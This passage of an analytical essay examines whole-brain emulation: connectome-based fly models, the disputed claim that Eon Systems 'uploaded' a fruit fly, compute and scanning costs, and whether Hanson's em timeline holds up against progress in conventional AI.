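That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would extend it, and 10 did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right about 87% of them. Without the screen, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

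Two other results are more impressive. With the real connection strengths, stimulating the sugar neurons always activated the motor neuron. When the researchers shuffled the strengths, stimulation activated it in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would suppress feeding but couldn't stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

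Neurons in the model stay silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit, and the model missed a cell type that may promote feeding by lifting inhibition. The model was also wrong about a type called Usnea. In real Usnea cells, disrupting neuropeptide processing impaired feeding much as silencing the cells did.

So a model with less cell-level detail than Hanson asks for can trace the path from a taste to a reflex. It mostly succeeds at identifying which neurons take part, and Shiu and colleagues didn't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. It also has no rule for learning, so a stimulus stops affecting it within a fraction of a second unless the resulting activity keeps circulating.

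### Training in place of measurement

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, giving each type its own properties (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The wiring was known, but 734 other numbers were not, such as how quickly each type's voltage responds and how strongly one type's synapses affect another type.

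They found these numbers by training the network rather than by measurement. They fed it scenes from an animated film and adjusted the numbers until a second network could estimate the speed and direction of movement at each point from the first network's activity. The model then reproduced known properties of real cells, including the directions of motion to which particular types respond most strongly. Its performance depended heavily on having the right wiring and the right pattern of excitation and inhibition.

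This method does use knowledge of function. The researchers knew that the circuit detects motion, and used that fact in place of measurements of its cells. They didn't have to know how it detects motion. Even knowing what a circuit does is more than Hanson's method is supposed to require, and that knowledge would be hard to supply for a human brain, because nobody can write down the task that most patches of cortex perform. The study doesn't show that such knowledge is necessary, though. With good enough measurements of all 64 cell types, the researchers might not have needed the film.

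### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking to slices of banana, stopping to groom itself and then eating, next to a flickering picture of its brain. Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, though he acknowledged that it couldn't form long-term memories.

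Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described a system built mostly from published parts. The brain model was by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and the visual system was Lappalainen's. The body was NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint physical simulation that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly.

Eon's own contribution was to connect them in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons set commands such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into leg movements. Eon's team chose by hand how some of the brain model's signals should affect the body. They described the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", since it has little influence on what the fly does.

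Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly. The same percentage of Shiu's 2024 predictions agreed with experiments, but Shiu's team obtained that result before the model had a body. Eon's technical account includes no test of how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026), in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argued that most of the behaviour came from the simulated body, which could already walk, groom and feed. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain, and the video would have looked much the same. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon modelled none of them. Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks that a real upload would have to respond to new situations as the original fly would and have realistic neural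 activity.

Andregg replied in an interview that uploading comes in levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston answered that by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it.

Soon afterwards, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body, using reinforcement learning to train a network to translate between the two. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that the combination could walk. The set-up may not be closely comparable to Eon's. The article says that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its parts, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen mappings and controllers trained by imitation. Even so, Brunton's result shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence for a brain model unless the wrong brain does worse. Shiu's original model had passed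 a test of this kind for the feeding reflex, but Eon published none for the virtual fly. Shiu told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Eon Systems lists Hanson, Sandberg and Kording (of the microprocessor study) as advisers, and Andregg thanked all three in his announcement. Eon credits five other people with the work on the fly. Readers should know about Hanson's role when he comments on this field, but it was Andregg who claimed to have uploaded a fly.

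### What nobody has measured

The main obstacle to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Schons estimates that the best single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in a mouse, 1% in a fly and almost none in a human. Even these recordings are usually too slow or too short. As of late 2025, no connectome included a full map of the molecules at its synapses, and scientists had very rarely recorded a brain's activity and then mapped the same brain's wiring.

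Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap between wiring data and activity data to persist. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and image a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain cell by cell may not happen until late this century, if ever. Engineers making a human em would therefore have to infer how its cells respond from a scan of a dead brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

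Larger brains might tolerate less accurate cell models. A commenter on Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay argues that each neuron in a worm has its own job, while in a brain with many more neurons the cells become more interchangeable and the wiring matters more. Another commenter replies that redundancy protects against errors that vary independently from cell to cell, but not against a missing chemical pathway that affects all of them. The first commenter proposes testing the cell models against small groups of living neurons in a dish, where such an error should already be visible. These tests can reveal only errors that appear under the conditions the experimenters choose.

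So far, cell-level knowledge and a wiring diagram have been enough to predict parts of a fly's reflexes, but not to reproduce a whole animal or anything it has learned. For an individual emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom say someone familiar with the original animal should be able to recognise it. Worms and flies can learn to avoid a smell, so researchers could train one, scan its brain, and test whether a model built from the scan avoids the smell too. Success would be much better evidence for Hanson's claim than a virtual fly that walks.

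## When ems would arrive, and whether other AI comes first

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems within roughly a century of 2016. In his talk on the book, he says the timing depends mostly on how finely the models must represent the brain's structure, because finer models take longer to develop and need cheaper computers. He thinks even the worst case is about a century.

Hanson's second reason to expect something large in that period is economic history. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson estimates roughly a month, and he suggests ems as the cause.

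The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that science progresses by finding mechanisms, not by assuming that the future will resemble the past. Two jumps are also very few to extrapolate from. The pattern would fit any technology that could replace workers, so it adds little to the case for ems in particular, and support for Hanson's date has to come from the three technologies.

### Computing power

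In 1994 Hanson used a figure of 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second for running an upload. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, and arrived at a similar number. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second (additions, multiplications and the like) would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed.

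The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Carlsmith estimated how much computation would match the brain's abilities given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. An em instead has to run the brain's own software, cell by cell. Modelling each neuron with five electrical compartments would take about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second in real time, ten thousand times Carlsmith's central figure.

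An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does less than 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second of the kind that brain simulations use. About 15 of them would reach Hanson's 1994 figure, while the five-compartment model would need about 200,000 without any shortcuts. Even these counts may be misleading, because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips.

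The largest attempt so far was still far from a full emulation. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in 2024. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the realistic number. If each GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, simulating one hour of brain time would cost about $3.4 million.

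Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 20,000 GPUs, and that the simulation would lose time moving data. Even if it ran in real time, it would cost $40,000 an hour at the same rent. To compete with a lawyer who charges $200 an hour, the price would have to halve nearly eight times. That could well happen within Hanson's century, though more detailed neurons would take more halvings.

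### The price of a scan

The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen a long way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it went from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so:

| Cost per neuron | Cost of one human brain |
|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 | $8.6 trillion |
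| $1 | $86 billion |
| 1 cent | $860 million |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030. That would be much faster than the past trend. The cost fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would reach $1 around 2060 and 1 cent in the 2090s.

The cost of mapping a brain could fall faster than this. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them use light microscopes, and can label neurons with proteins that show up in different colours. AI software does much of the tracing and correction.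 But nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

An expensive scan would be less of an obstacle to Hanson's scenario than expensive computing, because he expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Copies can share the cost of one scan, but each needs its own computing. An $86 billion scan shared among a million copies would cost $86,000 per copy, roughly a year's salary. These prices cover only the brain's wiring. A scan that also recorded the chemistry of each synapse would cost more, and neither scan's price includes the research needed to build the cell models.

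### An early attempt at a date

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg turned the three requirements into a forecast. He drew random values for the level of detail needed, the project's budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. In each of 100,000 runs, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. If emulation ever arrives, the model's median date is 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040.

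The median falls well within Hanson's century, but it isn't independent evidence for that timeline. Sandberg says that the model largely combines his own guesses, including that neuroscientists can work out how to turn scans into working models. The results also depended on the data used for computing costs. Computers arrived last in 56% of cases and neuroscience in 35%. With older cost figures, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, and in about half of the runs computers never became good enough.

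How suddenly ems arrive depends partly on which of the required technologies is ready last. If it is computing, people will have years of warning, because emulated animals will already work and the first human ems will be expensive. If it is neuroscience, cheap computers may already be available, and a breakthrough could lead to many ems at once. The 2025 finding that the main barrier is data rather than hardware makes the second case more likely than Sandberg's main result suggested.

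Recent estimates are at least as optimistic as Hanson's. Schons thinks the first human brain emulation is likely in the next few decades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human project, in about a decade or more, would cost more than $10 billion and need a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the field's goals.

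### Two to four centuries of AI research

Hanson's economic forecast depends both on when ems arrive and on what other AI can do by then. In the book, ems transform the economy because they can do nearly every job that people do, and no other technology can. If non-em AI (artificial intelligence that people build or train without copying a brain) already does those jobs more cheaply, there would be little demand for ems.

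Hanson expects non-em AI to arrive late because of what he heard from AI researchers with at least 20 years in their field. He asked them how far their field had come towards human-level abilities in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, reaching human level would take between 20/0.10 = 200 years and 20/0.05 = 400 years in total. After one century, when Hanson expects ems, AI would be a quarter to a half of the way there.

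The respondents were people Hanson happened to ask, and nobody had defined the scale they used to place their field. The assumption of constant speed is a bigger problem. If the distance covered doubles every two years, a field that has covered 6% of it is about eight years from the end. Most of the years the respondents judged also came before the boom in deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks.

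Progress since then has been far faster than his estimate implied. In 2012, near the start of that boom, no program could write a coherent page of prose on whatever subject a user chose. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

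A mathematics contest doesn't measure AI's distance from human level, because it involves no physical work and few jobs consist of problems stated as neatly as exam questions. Still, at Hanson's rate of at most half a percent a year, AI would have covered no more than 6.5% of the distance in those thirteen years, which is very hard to reconcile with such a large change.

Most forecasts for AI now give much earlier dates than forecasts for ems. Even the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many others, thinks AI will take decades, not centuries.

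### Would there still be work for ems?

Hanson separately argued in 2019 that ems would matter even if they had to compete with capable software. He observed that new technologies often don't fully replace old ones. People still walk, build with wood and buy paper books. An old technology survives longest when it has many different uses and the new one's advantage varies among them.

Mental work is extremely varied, so on this reasoning software should displace human brains gradually. Hanson thought this might happen faster because computer hardware keeps improving while brains don't. Ems would remove that advantage by running the brain's software on the same hardware as other software. They would also be cheaper than people, and could take back jobs that people had recently lost to software.

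He added that brain software is unusually well integrated, and that ordinary software would need unrealistically large investments to match it at what brains do best. He also thought it very unlikely that one team would find a few insights and suddenly build a machine better than people at almost everything. In September of that year, he told the research group AI Impacts that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

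The argument greatly raised his confidence. In the book, he gave an unconditional chance of at least 5% that its analysis would usefully inform a future situation, and at least 30% if its key assumptions held. In 2019 he put the unconditional chance that it would be a useful guide at 80%. The increase did not come from any advance in neuroscience. He had also made the test easier to pass by counting the book as relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income.

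Hanson offered to bet on the idea, with the time limit starting only when ems became as cheap as the median human worker. Ems would then have to earn an agreed share of world income before the economy had doubled a set number of times. The bet sets no date for ems to arrive, and it allows for a good deal of AI before them.

Hanson was partly right about how AI would develop. Several companies have powerful models, and no team got far ahead of the others in one leap. But the same model can now write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, so the variety of mental work gives brains much less of an advantage over AI than he expected.

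The claim about equal hardware is also weak because running on the same chips doesn't help an em much if it needs far more of them. A server with eight or sixteen GPUs can run a large language model, so the 20,000 GPUs for one simplified brain could run more than a thousand copies of the model. Engineers might reduce the number of chips an em needs by leaving out processes that its job doesn't require, but to do that safely they would need to know what those processes are for. An em made without that understanding is therefore likely to be expensive, at least at first.

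Hanson also has a bet with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence built without copying a brain. Barnett asked who would win in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In autumn 2024, the 71 forecasters who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. The same page listed another of Hanson's bets, that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning it.

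He has since been less definite about ems in some of his writing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting AI to dominate the economy within the next few centuries, perhaps as ems or perhaps in stranger forms. But he hasn't abandoned the scenario, and in 2026 he gave a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

### Does partial knowledge of the brain lead to AI first?

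A different objection is that even if engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, they would learn enough to build strong AI before they finished. Neuroscience advances piece by piece, and researchers might work out how cortical cells learn long before they can scan a whole person or model the effects of every hormone. An em needs all of those pieces, whereas an AI developer can take the useful ones and fill the gaps with something else, without having to preserve anyone's memories or sanity.

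Hanson's answer follows from his claim that emulation requires understanding only cells. In his interview with Horgan, he described what evolution gave humans as "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for code so tangled that it is hard to follow or to reuse in parts. On this view, an AI developer would learn about as much from cell models as someone who wants to write a chess program would learn from a list of a processor's instructions.

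This answer is good if AI developers have to design a mind's higher levels themselves, but modern developers don't. They choose simple artificial neurons and a rule for adjusting the connections, then train the network on huge amounts of data. The higher levels form during training, and the developers only partly understand them. A better learning rule is the kind of knowledge a good cell model would contain, so such a model could help developers even if nobody understood the rest of the brain.

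In 1994, Hanson compared two options, writing a new program from scratch and porting the old one. Training is a third option. Like porting, it is attractive because it produces a working system even though its makers can't fully explain it. Training has needed little neuroscience so far, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains. AI may therefore arrive before ems whether or not brain research helps.

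### Arriving second

None of this makes ems less feasible. AI has already made them more feasible by reducing the human labour needed to trace neurons, and stronger AI could design experiments and fit cell models. Some steps would still be slow, because laboratories would have to slice and image the tissue, and watch living cells for weeks to learn how they change. Even so, ems could come sooner with powerful AI than in the world Hanson described, where people do all the research themselves.

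Their uses would be different, though. Schons wants brain emulations mainly as scientific instruments, for instance to run some mental health experiments on a computer before trying them on living subjects. Others might want to become ems in the hope of surviving death. Neither use depends on ems being the cheapest workers.
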